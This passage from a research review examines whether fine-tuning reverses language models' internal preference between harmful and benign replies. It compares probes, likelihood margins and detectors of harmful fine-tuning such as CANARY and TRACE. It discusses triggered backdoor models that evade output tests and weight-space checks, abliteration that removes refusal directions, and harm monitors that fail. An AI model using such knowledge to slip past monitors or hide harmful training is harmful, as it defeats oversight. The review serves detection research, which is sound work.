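To find the pairs responsible for the drop, Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's activations were for its two responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar activations prevented the drop, and refusals increased. Using a different set of pairs with clearer contrasts also prevented the drop, as did adding an SFT term to the loss, though refusals rose less with the SFT term.

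All of this evidence is about DPO. SFT never lowers the probability of a chosen reply, so the "No" over "Never" mechanism doesn't apply to it, and here SFT was part of the fix. The refusal figures measure what the models wrote, so we can at most infer a reversed preference from them. Llama's refusals fell from a clear majority to a clear minority, which would fit a reversed preference, but Gemma still refused more than half of the time.

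### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the learning-dynamics theory to SFT and a whole class of replies. Their score S is the probability that the model writes an aligned reply, such as a safe one. In the simplest case, with one-token replies and no spillover between tokens, a step changes it by

ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · [ D − S · N₊ + (1 − S) · N₋ ]

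D, the driving force, is the training data's similarity to the model's aligned replies minus its similarity to the model's non-aligned replies. The other two terms, N₊ and N₋, form the rebound force. N₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned replies, which measures how concentrated the probability is on a few of them. It is 1 if the model always uses the same reply and 0.1 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten. N₋ is the same measure for non-aligned replies.

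If a model is safe 90% of the time and has ten equally likely unsafe replies but only one safe reply, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely safe replies instead, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker. So a model that learned safety as one stock refusal should lose it faster than a model that learned many safe replies.

In the simple formula, the rebound depends only on the model's present probabilities, not on an earlier state as the name suggests. It arises because the model assigns probability to safe replies that the new training data doesn't contain. If the data matched the model's own replies exactly, D would cancel the rebound and S would not change.

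The rebound can also carry S past one half without any harmful data. With no driving force, S stops changing when S · N₊ equals (1 − S) · N₋. This happens at 50% if safe and unsafe replies are equally narrow, and at about 9% if there is one safe reply and ten unsafe ones. Safe replies that are too narrow could therefore cause a reversal, but only if the narrowness of the replies stays fixed during training, which it probably doesn't.

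Huang and colleagues tested the account on base models they had first fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They trained the models on safe replies and then on unsafe ones, or on misaligned replies and then on benign ones. In both directions, the score quickly returned to its starting level, no matter how long the initial training lasted. This is weak evidence for a rebound force, because the later data directly trained the opposite behaviour.

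A better test varied how uniform the safe replies in the training data were, from one fixed template to a deliberately diverse set. Models trained on more uniform replies reached lower safety rates. In later training, they also lost safety faster than other models starting from the same level, even when the later data consisted of ordinary instructions that had little to do with safety.

Huang and colleagues also report that earlier training still affects a model after it has been reversed. They trained models one way, reversed the training until scores were back near the starting level, and then resumed the original training. Models that had initially trained for longer relearned faster, even though all the models had similar scores when training resumed. They call this effect rehearsal priming, and they found it for safety, misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews.

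The experimental results match the predicted directions, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure the forces, which they consider intractable to do in models of this size. They used a classifier to judge written answers or the sentiment of the text, and never compared the likelihoods of fixed harmful and benign texts. Their results support an account of why behaviour can reverse, but don't show whether the likelihood margin also reverses.

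### When one step is a poor guide

The accounts so far describe small training steps, but the total effect of many steps isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects. Training changes the gradients, so a training text that has no overlap with the margin at first might have some later.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless tasks can degrade its alignment. In its theory, alignment is concentrated in a few directions of weight space along which small changes have large effects. The first updates may avoid these directions, but the curvature of the training loss bends later updates into them, so a check of the initial gradients could miss the problem. Under the theory's assumptions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

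The fourth-power law predicts a slow start, but the margins of the Llama reward model covered about 70% of their eventual distance in the first sixth of training. The two don't conflict, because those reward models were trained directly on harmful preferences, which had a large first-order effect. The law would matter for harmless data, where the first-order effect is small.

### Activations that barely turn

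A reversal may not require a large change inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests or calling software tools. Afterwards, the average cosine similarity between the old and new activations for the same text was at least 0.960 in all three layers examined.

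Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The largest dictionary had 262,144 features, many with a recognisable meaning. Researchers had trained the autoencoder on the model before this fine-tuning, and Chopra left it unchanged. The feature lists' similarity fell much further.

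| Training task | Activations, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for logical inference, but the detailed results support the higher number.

The margin can reverse even when activations before and after fine-tuning have a high cosine similarity. Activations for different texts usually have a large part in common, which dominates the cosine, and the differences between texts are small by comparison. A cosine of 0.96 still allows a turn of 16°. To reverse the Llama reward model's average margin after medical training, the activations needed to turn by only about 12° for sound replies and 4° for harmful ones (cosines of 0.98 and 0.998). The reversed model could therefore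 have looked almost unchanged to anyone who checked only the similarity of its activations.

However, the drop in feature similarity doesn't show a reversal or even a loss of information. A feature switches on only when the activation passes a threshold, so a small shift can turn many features on or off. Chopra didn't measure how much a random shift of the same size lowers similarity, so it's unclear how much of the drop any disturbance would cause. The experiments also didn't measure whether harmful and benign texts swapped order on any feature.

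The paper concludes that safety training disrupts early layers more than other training does, based on 30 flipped features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the analysis kept ten flipped features for each direction of change that stood out, so these counts only mean that three directions stood out in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

### Does safety have a direction that could reverse?

Models may not have a separate harm signal. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models for a subspace, or set of directions, specific to safety. They took the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, and kept only the part of later fine-tuning updates that lay along them. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this made training on mathematics more useful and training on harmful data more harmful.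 When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, removing the part along the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the activations. They took 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful prompts, and compared the main directions in which the activations varied. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. They conclude that harmful and safe behaviour can't be separated linearly.

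That conclusion is stronger than the activation test supports. Suppose harmful and benign activations vary along the same thousand directions by the same amounts, but the harmful ones have a higher average along one of them. The two subspaces are then identical, but a probe can still separate the classes by that average. The frozen probes that kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995 after harmful fine-tuning show that a separating direction exists, even if they partly detect topic and wording. Subspace overlap, like the Fisher score and CKA, has no sign, so it can't reveal a reversal.

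The weight experiments are a more serious objection. If harmful and useful learning use the same directions in weight space, fine-tuning can't change a model's harmfulness without changing other things too. That makes side effects like those in the two-feature example more likely and harder to prevent, because protecting the directions that matter for safety would also block much of the useful learning.

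### Which explanation fits which case

The likely causes of a reversal make different predictions, though several can act in the same run.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Best-fitting case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training towards harm | Style-matched pairs reverse after harmful training, but not after harmless training in the same style | Reward models trained on harmful preferences |
| Shared style | Harmless training in that style also raises the margin, and matching the test pairs removes the rise | Qwen3Guard after training on harmless lookalikes |
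| Small starting margin | Pairs that start near zero reverse, even if they move no further than others | Qwen's relationship advice after SFT |
| Changed readout | Frozen probes keep their order while the outputs change, and restoring earlier activations doesn't bring the old outputs back | None clearly; chat models that lost their refusals fit the first half |

Direct training is the best-supported explanation for the reward models. The politeness control removed most of the margin but kept its sign, and only training on harmful preferences reversed it. The explanation also fits Llama's reversal under DPO, where the chosen and rejected replies hedged about equally, but that case is less secure because Puri and Prakash trained no chat model on harmless preferences for comparison.

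The evidence that shared style causes reversals comes mostly from related cases. Qwen3Guard seemed to rank harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order when the test requests differed in wording, but in the right order when the wording matched. In the reasoning models whose confidence became higher on wrong answers, the cause was repetitive text rather than a new judgement of correctness. In the toy model, supervised fine-tuning on harmless data reverses the harmful–benign margin through style, but no published experiment has shown this effect.

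A small starting margin explains much of the variation between subjects in Puri and Prakash's SFT results. If the margins of individual pairs follow a bell curve, we can use the share of pairs above zero to work out how many standard deviations the average is from zero. Llama's financial pairs went from 13% to 46% after financial SFT, a shift of about 1.0 standard deviations, but stayed below half. Qwen's relationship pairs went from 39% to 64% after medical SFT, a shift of only about 0.6, but reversed because they had started much closer to zero. Overall, medical SFT shifted Llama by about 0.8 and Qwen by about 0.7, and Llama ended just above half while Qwen ended just below, so the difference between a marginal reversal and a weakening was mostly one of degree. In the reward models, compression first made the margins small, and a rotation of a few degrees was then enough to change the order.

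A changed readout means that the model still represents the distinction but later computations use it differently. This explanation fits the chat models, where restoring the original activations at a middle layer brought back most refusals. The damage in that run was therefore in how the lower layers prepared the input for a readout that still worked. The explanation fits the reward models poorly if "readout" means the output weights, which rotated by less than half a degree while the activations shifted.

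For SFT on harmful advice, we can't yet separate the effect of direct training from that of shared style, since hedging may account for part of the rise in the margins. In the toy model, we can separate the two only by comparing harmful training with harmless training in the same tone. Puri and Prakash ran only the harmful training.

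## How often reversals have been found

Clear reversals are uncommon in the experiments described so far, and many come from a single study. The table lists the main results, starting with signals based on a model's own probabilities or rewards, then the labels that guard models give, then signals read from activations.

| Signal | Model | Training | Outcome | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harmful and sound advice | Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, harmful | Reversal | Puri and Prakash |
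| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, harmful | Marginal reversal | Puri and Prakash |
| Same | Qwen3-8B | SFT, harmful | Weakening or collapse | Puri and Prakash |
| Same | Qwen3-8B | DPO, harmful | Weakening | Puri and Prakash |
| Reward | Two Skywork reward models | Reward training, harmful | Reversal | Puri and Prakash |
| Reward | Same | Reward training, harmless | Weakening | Puri and Prakash |
| Likelihood of misaligned and aligned answers | Qwen2.5-3B | SFT, harmful | Possible collapse | Haseeb and Tahir |
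| Likelihood of toxic and civil text | GPT-2 small | REPO, against toxicity | Strengthening | Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues |
| Probability of opening with a refusal | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SFT, harmful | Reversal | Tian and colleagues |
| Refusals in written answers | Llama-3-8B | DPO, in favour of refusing | Reversal, inferred | Razin and colleagues |
| Likelihood of true and false answers | Qwen2.5-3B | Continued pretraining, false | Reversal, inferred | Churina and colleagues |
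| Confidence in right and wrong answers | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | SFT, shortened reasoning | Reversal, but on different texts | Zeng and colleagues |
| Guard's labels | Llama Guard 3 | Labelled examples | Threshold shift | Sandoval and Topcu |
| Guard's labels | Qwen3Guard | Labelled examples with harmless lookalikes | Apparent reversal, due to wording | Karne |
| Frozen harm probe | Six chat models | SFT, harmful | Threshold shift | *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* |
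| Refitted harm probe | Three chat models | SFT, harmful | No collapse, sign untested | Tian and colleagues |
| Frozen toxicity probe | Gemma-3-1B | SFT, toxic | Order kept | Wehner and Fritz |
| Frozen toxicity probe | Gemma-3-1B | DPO, against toxicity | Weakening in one run of three | Wehner and Fritz |
| Frozen harm probe | Eight successors of four base models | Ordinary post-training | No change | Tsatsos |
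| Frozen truth probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary post-training | No change | Du and colleagues |
| Truth probe | Gemma-2-9B | Reinforcement learning, lying to rivals | False reversal | Jayabahu |
| Unsigned class separation | Granite Guardian | SFT, harmless | Collapse, if the activations are valid | Hossain and colleagues |
| Same | Llama Guard 3 | SFT, harmless | Weakening, sign untested | Hossain and colleagues |
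| Same | WildGuard | SFT, harmless | Separation kept, sign untested | Hossain and colleagues |

### Where the reversals cluster

The clearest pattern is that all the measured reversals are in probabilities or rewards, and none is in a probe for harm, toxicity or truth. Differences between models don't fully explain this. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, six models stopped refusing, but frozen probes on those same models still ranked harmful and harmless prompts in the same order.

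However, preference and recognition are hard to separate in reward models. The direction of their output weights barely changed during training, so the reward is nearly equivalent to a frozen probe's score, and it reversed. Scores along a fixed direction in the activations can therefore reverse when the training loss acts directly on that direction and the labels are swapped. Wehner and Fritz trained against a frozen probe without causing a reversal, but their penalty never rewarded civil text for scoring higher.

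All the measured reversals between harmful and benign replies followed training on harmful data. There is little evidence that harmless data is safer, because few studies have tested it. The politeness controls are the only runs on harmless data with a signed preference measured before and after training, and they trained reward models. Nobody seems to have measured the likelihood margin on matched harmful and benign replies before and after SFT on harmless data. Two rows also show that some signals can change direction without harmful data. Shortened reasoning texts reversed a confidence signal, and preference pairs meant to teach refusal made Llama-3-8B refuse less than half the time.

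Only Puri and Prakash compare training objectives on the same data. Harmful reward training reversed the preference in all four runs, DPO reversed it in two of four, and SFT produced marginal results in two of four. This doesn't establish that DPO is more dangerous than SFT, because DPO moved Llama further than SFT did but moved Qwen less, and SFT clearly reversed the preference for refusing in another model.

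### Twelve models at once

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* applies one method to more models than most of the studies in the table. It covers 12 models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with three versions from each family: the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" copy of the tuned model, whose weights were edited to remove the direction that carries refusal. The models are small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

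A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982, ranging from 0.970 to 0.991. It caught 79.7% of harmful prompts when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. A simpler direction, the difference between the two class averages, had an AUROC only 0.007 lower, at 0.975, but caught 70.6% of harmful prompts, about nine percentage points fewer.

Most of the gap between the two measures is arithmetic. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.982 means that the class averages are 2.97 spreads apart, and the share caught at 1% false alarms is

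Φ(2.97 − 2.33) = 0.74

which is close to the measured figure. The AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, including many that would flag far too much harmless text to be useful.

The abliterated models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of those of the tuned models. This rules out a collapse after abliteration, but it would have missed a reversal because a new direction was fitted for each model. Applying each base model's class-difference direction unchanged to its tuned and abliterated versions does test for a reversal. The AUROC was at least 0.900 in all eight cases, so none had reversed.

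The lowest AUROC, 0.900, was for the abliterated Gemma-3, where the base model's direction caught only 10.0% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A direction fitted on the abliterated model caught about 71%. The cut-off was chosen again for each model, so a threshold shift can't explain the loss. A useless score would catch 1%, so the signal still pointed the right way, but the AUROC alone would make a severe loss of detection look like mild weakening.

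In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim found the same problem with a fixed cut-off. They tested frozen probes on 16 public model updates, two of them with a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so there were no reversals. But threshold shifts were common in this sample. The false-alarm rate, set to 1% beforehand, at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

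The two studies make it unlikely that routine updates often reverse a harm probe, but they provide little evidence about harmful fine-tuning. The 12-model study compares developers' own post-training and a weight edit, and the 16 updates in the other study are mostly ordinary releases.

### Six objectives, judged by outputs

A fair comparison of objectives needs the same model and data throughout. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, came close to this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four other chat models on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and computer security, using SFT, DPO and four variants:

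- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token, such as "safe", before each example.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the request.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

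They then measured task performance, how often five jailbreak prompts succeeded, and how far the models endorsed statements expressing narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy.

With little training, the objectives hardly differed in safety. With more training on mathematics, SFT and DPO made Llama the most vulnerable to one well-known jailbreak, while ORPO made it the least vulnerable. ORPO's greater safety came with lower ability. After 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

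The differences between objectives are less clear when averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training. On mathematics, ORPO had the lowest rate at 6.8%, but SFT's 8.5% was lower than the 11.5% for KL regularisation, which was supposed to protect the model. On the other three subjects, the rates for all objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The data also differed somewhat, because DPO and ORPO, unlike SFT, used unsafe replies as the rejected half of their pairs.

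The measurements by Vennemeyer and colleagues show that the objective affects how easily some jailbreaks succeed. None of them is a likelihood margin or a probe score, so they can't show whether any objective reverses the preference between harmful and benign replies. Scoring one fixed set of reply pairs with each of their models would have answered that with little extra work.

### Why the table gives no rate

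No one seems to have published a count of sign changes across a large, systematic sample of fine-tuned models. The closest work is a study by Duan, described by Shire and Kim, of whether probes survive fine-tuning and compression. It includes a grid of 216 combinations, and a repair method succeeded on all 111 "stale" ones that needed it. Duan's criteria for staleness use the AUROC, so both collapses and reversals can count as stale. Duan also chose the grid to test repairs, so 111 out of 216 isn't an estimate of how often probes fail in general.

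Counting rows in the table above would be no better, because the result depends on what one counts as a case. Of the 14 LoRA runs Puri and Prakash report, six (43%) are clear reversals. If we add the 72 frozen-probe measurements from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, none of which is a reversal, the rate drops to 7%. Neither rate is very informative, because the 72 measurements come from only six models, each measured at four depths in three training runs, and the two studies measure different signals.

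Many studies also use measures that can't detect a reversal, such as Fisher scores and refitted probes. The 12-model study reports an "effective AUROC", the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. This is reasonable for directions fitted without labels, because their sign is arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether harmful prompts scored higher than benign ones in one version of a model and lower in another.

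Puri and Prakash did one medical SFT run per model, so their borderline results are uncertain. Another random seed might have put Llama or Qwen on the other side of 50%.

Where a researcher measures the signal can matter as much as the training. *First Token Matters* (2026) compared models tuned for reasoning with ordinary chat models on harmful requests. The two groups had partly similar activations along refusal directions while processing the request, but the reasoning models' activations dropped sharply at the first token of the reply. A probe at the end of the request would have missed most of that drop. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs. After this training, confidence was useful early in a reply's reasoning but could later reverse, becoming higher for wrong answers.

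A signal's sign can change even when the model's weights stay the same. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) fitted a formula that combined six signals to pick out correct answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on answer confidence was +0.129 with reasoning switched off and −0.176 with it switched on. Because the six signals were fitted jointly, the sign may partly reflect overlap between confidence and the other five. Still, a survey that ran the original model in one mode and its fine-tuned version in the other could record a reversal that training hadn't caused.

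Selective publication probably distorts the apparent rate of reversals further. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of experiments produce a reversal, and researchers publish all of those but only one in five of the rest. Reversals would then make up 21% of published results. Reversals may also be underreported, since unsigned measures hide them and a finding that the probe still works can be striking too. Shire and Kim guarded against selective reporting by registering their predictions in advance and reporting all 137 registered entries, including the failed ones.

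### A census that would give a rate

Estimating how often reversals occur requires a defined population of models, which public model collections can provide. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face that were tagged as derived from four small base models. They used keywords, documentation and manual review to select 14 models for their main tests, including the originals. Of the seven fine-tuned or edited Llama models, six scored 1 to 14 points lower on safety than Meta's chat model, and one scored 6 points higher. These results don't give a rate of reversals, because the tests judged written answers rather than the models' internal ability to tell harmful from benign text, and because Han and Takahashi deliberately chose well-documented and varied models. But there are enough models among the 2,700 to sample for an estimate.

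Researchers could estimate the rate by drawing derivatives at random from such a list, after removing near-copies such as compressed versions of the same model. They would score one fixed set of matched harmful and benign replies under each derivative and its parent, using identical prompts. They would also apply a probe trained on the parent to both models, then refit it on the derivative to distinguish a reversal from a collapse. The models would not have to generate any text, so this would take fairly little compute. Only derivatives whose parent had a clear preference could count towards the rate.

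The sample would have to be much larger than anything so far. If a random sample of n independent models contains no reversals, the highest rate still compatible with that at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Neither the four model families in the 12-model study nor the 16 public updates showed a reversal. Even if we treat both as random samples, the true reversal rate could be as high as 53% for the families and 17% for the updates, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at that confidence would take 59 models with no reversals, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299. Models that share a parent or a training set tend to behave alike, so the number needed in practice would be higher.

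With hundreds of models, some would also pass the test for a reversal by chance. If 100 derivatives had no preference, two or three would have a 95% interval entirely on the harmful side. The census should therefore check every apparent reversal on a second set of replies. It should also report the rate both unweighted and weighted by downloads, because a reversal matters less in a model that few people use.

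A census of public models could show how common reversals are but not what causes them, because these models are often released without their training data. Finding the causes would take a separate experiment that applies SFT, DPO and reward training to several parent models, using each method once with harmful data and once with harmless data in the same style, and repeating every combination with at least a few random seeds.

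## Whether tests of model outputs would notice a reversal

Most testers check a fine-tuned model's safety only by asking it a few hundred questions and counting the harmful answers. This catches many harmful fine-tunes, but it can miss a reversed likelihood margin, because a model can assign a higher probability to the worse of two answers and still be very unlikely to write either.

### Two answers that the model will never write

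Suppose a model assigns a sound answer an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and a harmful answer to the same question −1.0. If each answer is 100 tokens long, the totals are −90 and −100, so the sound answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. If fine-tuning swaps the two values, the harmful answer's average minus the sound answer's goes from −0.1 to +0.1, and the model now prefers the harmful answer. But the two probabilities are about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which are too small for anyone to expect to see the model write either answer, before or after fine-tuning.

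Any particular 100-token answer is improbable, even one the model does write. The model's behaviour depends on the total probability of all the harmful answers it could give, in every wording. If its typical answers have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, each is e⁶⁰ times as likely as the better of the two test answers, so the order of the test answers is a poor guide to what the model will write. A reversed margin on hundreds of varied pairs is better evidence of a broad change, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

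Sampling answers can also miss rare misalignment. Puri and Prakash found no misaligned answers among the 800 they sampled after DPO. But if the true rate were 0.37%, 800 independent answers would still include no misaligned ones about 5% of the time (0.9963⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million answers would include about 3,700 misaligned ones. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 answers, none of them misaligned.

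Some researchers think only the written answers should count. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that an evaluation should reflect both which answers people prefer and how common those answers are, and proves that only a form of win rate (how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's) does both. A likelihood comparison between two fixed replies ignores how common they are. Chen and colleagues used such comparisons to find out what DPO training does, and they don't recommend them as a measure of a model's quality. The likelihood margin is also best used to study the effects of training.

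### Internal signs of harmful training

Parekh (2026) reports in *CANARY* that harmful training shows up in activations well before it shows up in text. In the main experiments, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. CANARY runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and computes the difference between their activations. A sparse autoencoder converts this difference into a list of features. CANARY drops the features linked to writing style and uses the squared length of the rest as the score. It flags the fine-tuned model if the score is far above that of a harmless fine-tune.

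CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every share of harmful data, including 1%. The output test, which exaggerated the difference between the two models' token probabilities to bring out rare behaviour, found nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

However, the output test was very small. It used 30 prompts and counted as positive only if more than 5% of the answers were harmful, which meant at least two. A model that answered harmfully 5% of the time would produce fewer than two harmful answers in 55% of such tests. Even zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of 9.5%. The test was first positive at 7.5% harmful data, but a larger test might well have been positive at a lower percentage. In the paper's repair experiment, a model with 5% harmful data had a harm rate of 70%, which is hard to reconcile with clean outputs unless the prompts were very different.

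CANARY's AUROC was lower on SmolLM2-1.7B (about 0.82) and on models fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA (0.82 to 0.86). Parekh argues that such a small adapter also limits how much lasting harm an attacker can train into a model. That is doubtful, because earlier work that Puri and Prakash cite produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested CANARY on four larger models and got AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.73. They mostly used rank-8 adapters on a subset of the weights, so this may be the same weakness. Their own method, TRACE, needs only the weights. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compares this update with average updates from three kinds of training: on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. It approximates the update as

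γ_C · (harmful average) + γ_N · (average of the other two)

with neither coefficient below zero. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

Across 760 fine-tuned models, the TRACE score rose with the share of harmful examples (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). In the best control, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.988, so it detects what the training taught and not just whether the prompts were harmful. With 5% harmful examples, it separated harmful from benign fine-tunes with an AUROC of 0.995.

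Models with higher TRACE scores were also easier to attack successfully, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93, so their outputs had changed too. The study doesn't compare TRACE with an output test when only a small share of the training data is harmful, so we can't tell which would detect the change first. Ordinary output testing failed most clearly on models trained to write toxic text after a trigger phrase. They did so at least 99.7% of the time with the phrase, while their toxicity on ordinary prompts stayed at 0.003 to 0.005. TRACE also failed on these models. Its AUROC was 0.232, meaning its scores usually ranked models in the wrong order, and adding triggered models to the reference set raised the AUROC only to 0.721.

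*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked activations during training. Its alarm went off at or before the change in behaviour in 20 of 24 runs that turned dangerous. This count includes ties, so it doesn't show how often the alarm gave advance warning. The paper recommends using the alarm to decide when to run behavioural tests.

CANARY squares the change in activations and TRACE uses only weights, so neither can detect whether a harm signal has changed sign. Parekh reports one sign change, in which suppressing a few features took the average logit of harmful completions from +1.78 to −1.96. The paper treats this as a switch from steering towards harm to steering towards refusal. But zero isn't a neutral point for a raw logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Showing such a switch would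 have required a comparison with benign completions.

### Monitors that did no better than the model's own refusals

Reading a model's activations is useful only if it reveals something the model's behaviour does not. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 chat models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They compared 38 ways of scoring requests from activations with the simplest available signal of harm, the model's own refusal. The 2,248 test requests were hard to classify because harmful ones sounded innocent and harmless ones sounded suspicious.

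A model either refuses a request or doesn't, so its refusals have a fixed false-alarm rate. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each score's cut-off to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, typically 4.5% of them. The table gives medians across the models. Latent Guard is an existing monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests.

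| Alarm | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
| Text-only classifier, same training examples as the probe | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Mishra and colleagues argue that the activation score in the last row mostly reflects the model's decision to refuse, although it looks like a success for activations. They looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that depended only on the request would be the same for both models, so it couldn't predict which one refused. Every score that clearly beat refusal did predict this. A linear probe at that position also got worse when trained on more harm labels, going from 8 points better than refusal with 100 examples per class to 2.5 points worse with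 2,000. If the probe had been detecting harm itself, more labels should have helped.

Part of the gain also came from the method of counting refusals, which searched replies for stock phrases and so missed refusals worded differently. Of the 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

The one exception involved harmless requests that contained violent words, such as one for synonyms for "murder" in an essay. With the cut-off set on these requests alone, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught about 50 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. At that cut-off, however, one of the probes flagged 59% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4% of them.

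This is strong evidence against using activations as an independent check on an intact chat model, but weaker evidence about models after harmful fine-tuning, because all 15 models could still refuse. After the attacks in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the models hardly ever refused, so refusal was nearly useless for detecting harmful requests. Judging by its AUROCs on new prompts, the frozen probe would catch about 16–46% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, if the scores follow bell curves of equal spread. By the same estimate, the classifier that saw only the words would catch 14%. A separate text classifier may therefore do nearly as well as the weakest of these probes, and fine-tuning the chat model can't damage it.

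Mishra and colleagues also tested only whether monitors can spot a harmful request, not whether they can spot a model that someone has tampered with, which is the aim of CANARY and TRACE.

### Output tests are noisy after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* illustrates how much results can vary by chance. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a compliance rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another. If the scores differed only because of random word choice in the answers, five of them would typically fall within five percentage points of each other. One model refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse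 in another.

Fine-tuning raised compliance substantially in every combination. Output tests can therefore detect a large loss of safety, but a single run isn't enough to rank two models whose scores differ by only a few points.

An output test can also report harm that isn't there. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets. One dataset contained multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered safety questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard 3 classified many of these replies as unsafe. In the version best at the science questions, the share of replies classified as harmful had risen from 27% to 49%.

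Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that a safety score should be read alongside measures of capability, including whether the replies make sense. Their results also depended on which questions they used. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. *SafeTune* (2026) uses several safety benchmarks for this reason. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) adds a second judge, which checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request.

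Output tests sometimes miss harmful behaviour because their prompts don't trigger it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), a language model audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes. Several of the harmful models behaved well unless the request took a particular form. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor caught 19.4% of the harmful cases with a standard safety benchmark alone and 56.2% with a full set of tools, including access to the training data. When it could already see the training data and query the models, letting it adapt the benchmark to what it had found raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7%. Better-chosen prompts can therefore catch some of what a standard output test misses, without examining activations.

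### Asking the model about itself

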